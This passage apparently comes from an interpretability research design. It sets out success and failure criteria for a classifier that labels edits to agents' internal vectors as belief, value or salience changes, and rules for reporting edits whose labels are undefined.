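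| Distilled network | The classifier with internal measurements does as well as on PlaNet, within 5 points | It does worse than that | The edited student doesn't behave like the edited PlaNet |
| Network with a known variable | At least 80% of belief and value edits correct, and at most 10% of random edits labeled as either | Misses either target | The edit acts through unassigned units, or fails the swap test |
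| Ordinary policy | The label predicts new tests better than every other label does | Another label predicts them better | Two labels predict them equally well |

The ordinary policy needs a different standard because there is no record of the right label. The experimenter can give the classifier half of the tests and use its label to predict the results of the others. For example, if the classifier labels the top-right vector "belief", the experimenter would predict that the vector has no effect where the path is already open. If none of the three explanations (a changed belief, a changed value or a salience edit) predicts the new results, the correct label is "neither".

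Edits with undefined labels are excluded from the accuracy calculation, so the experimenter may be tempted to call every difficult edit undefined. To prevent this, the experimenter should apply the criteria for undefined labels before seeing the classifier's verdicts, and publish the number of excluded edits next to the accuracy. If more than half of the edits to an agent have undefined labels, the result for that agent counts as neither a success nor a failure, however well the classifier does on the rest.
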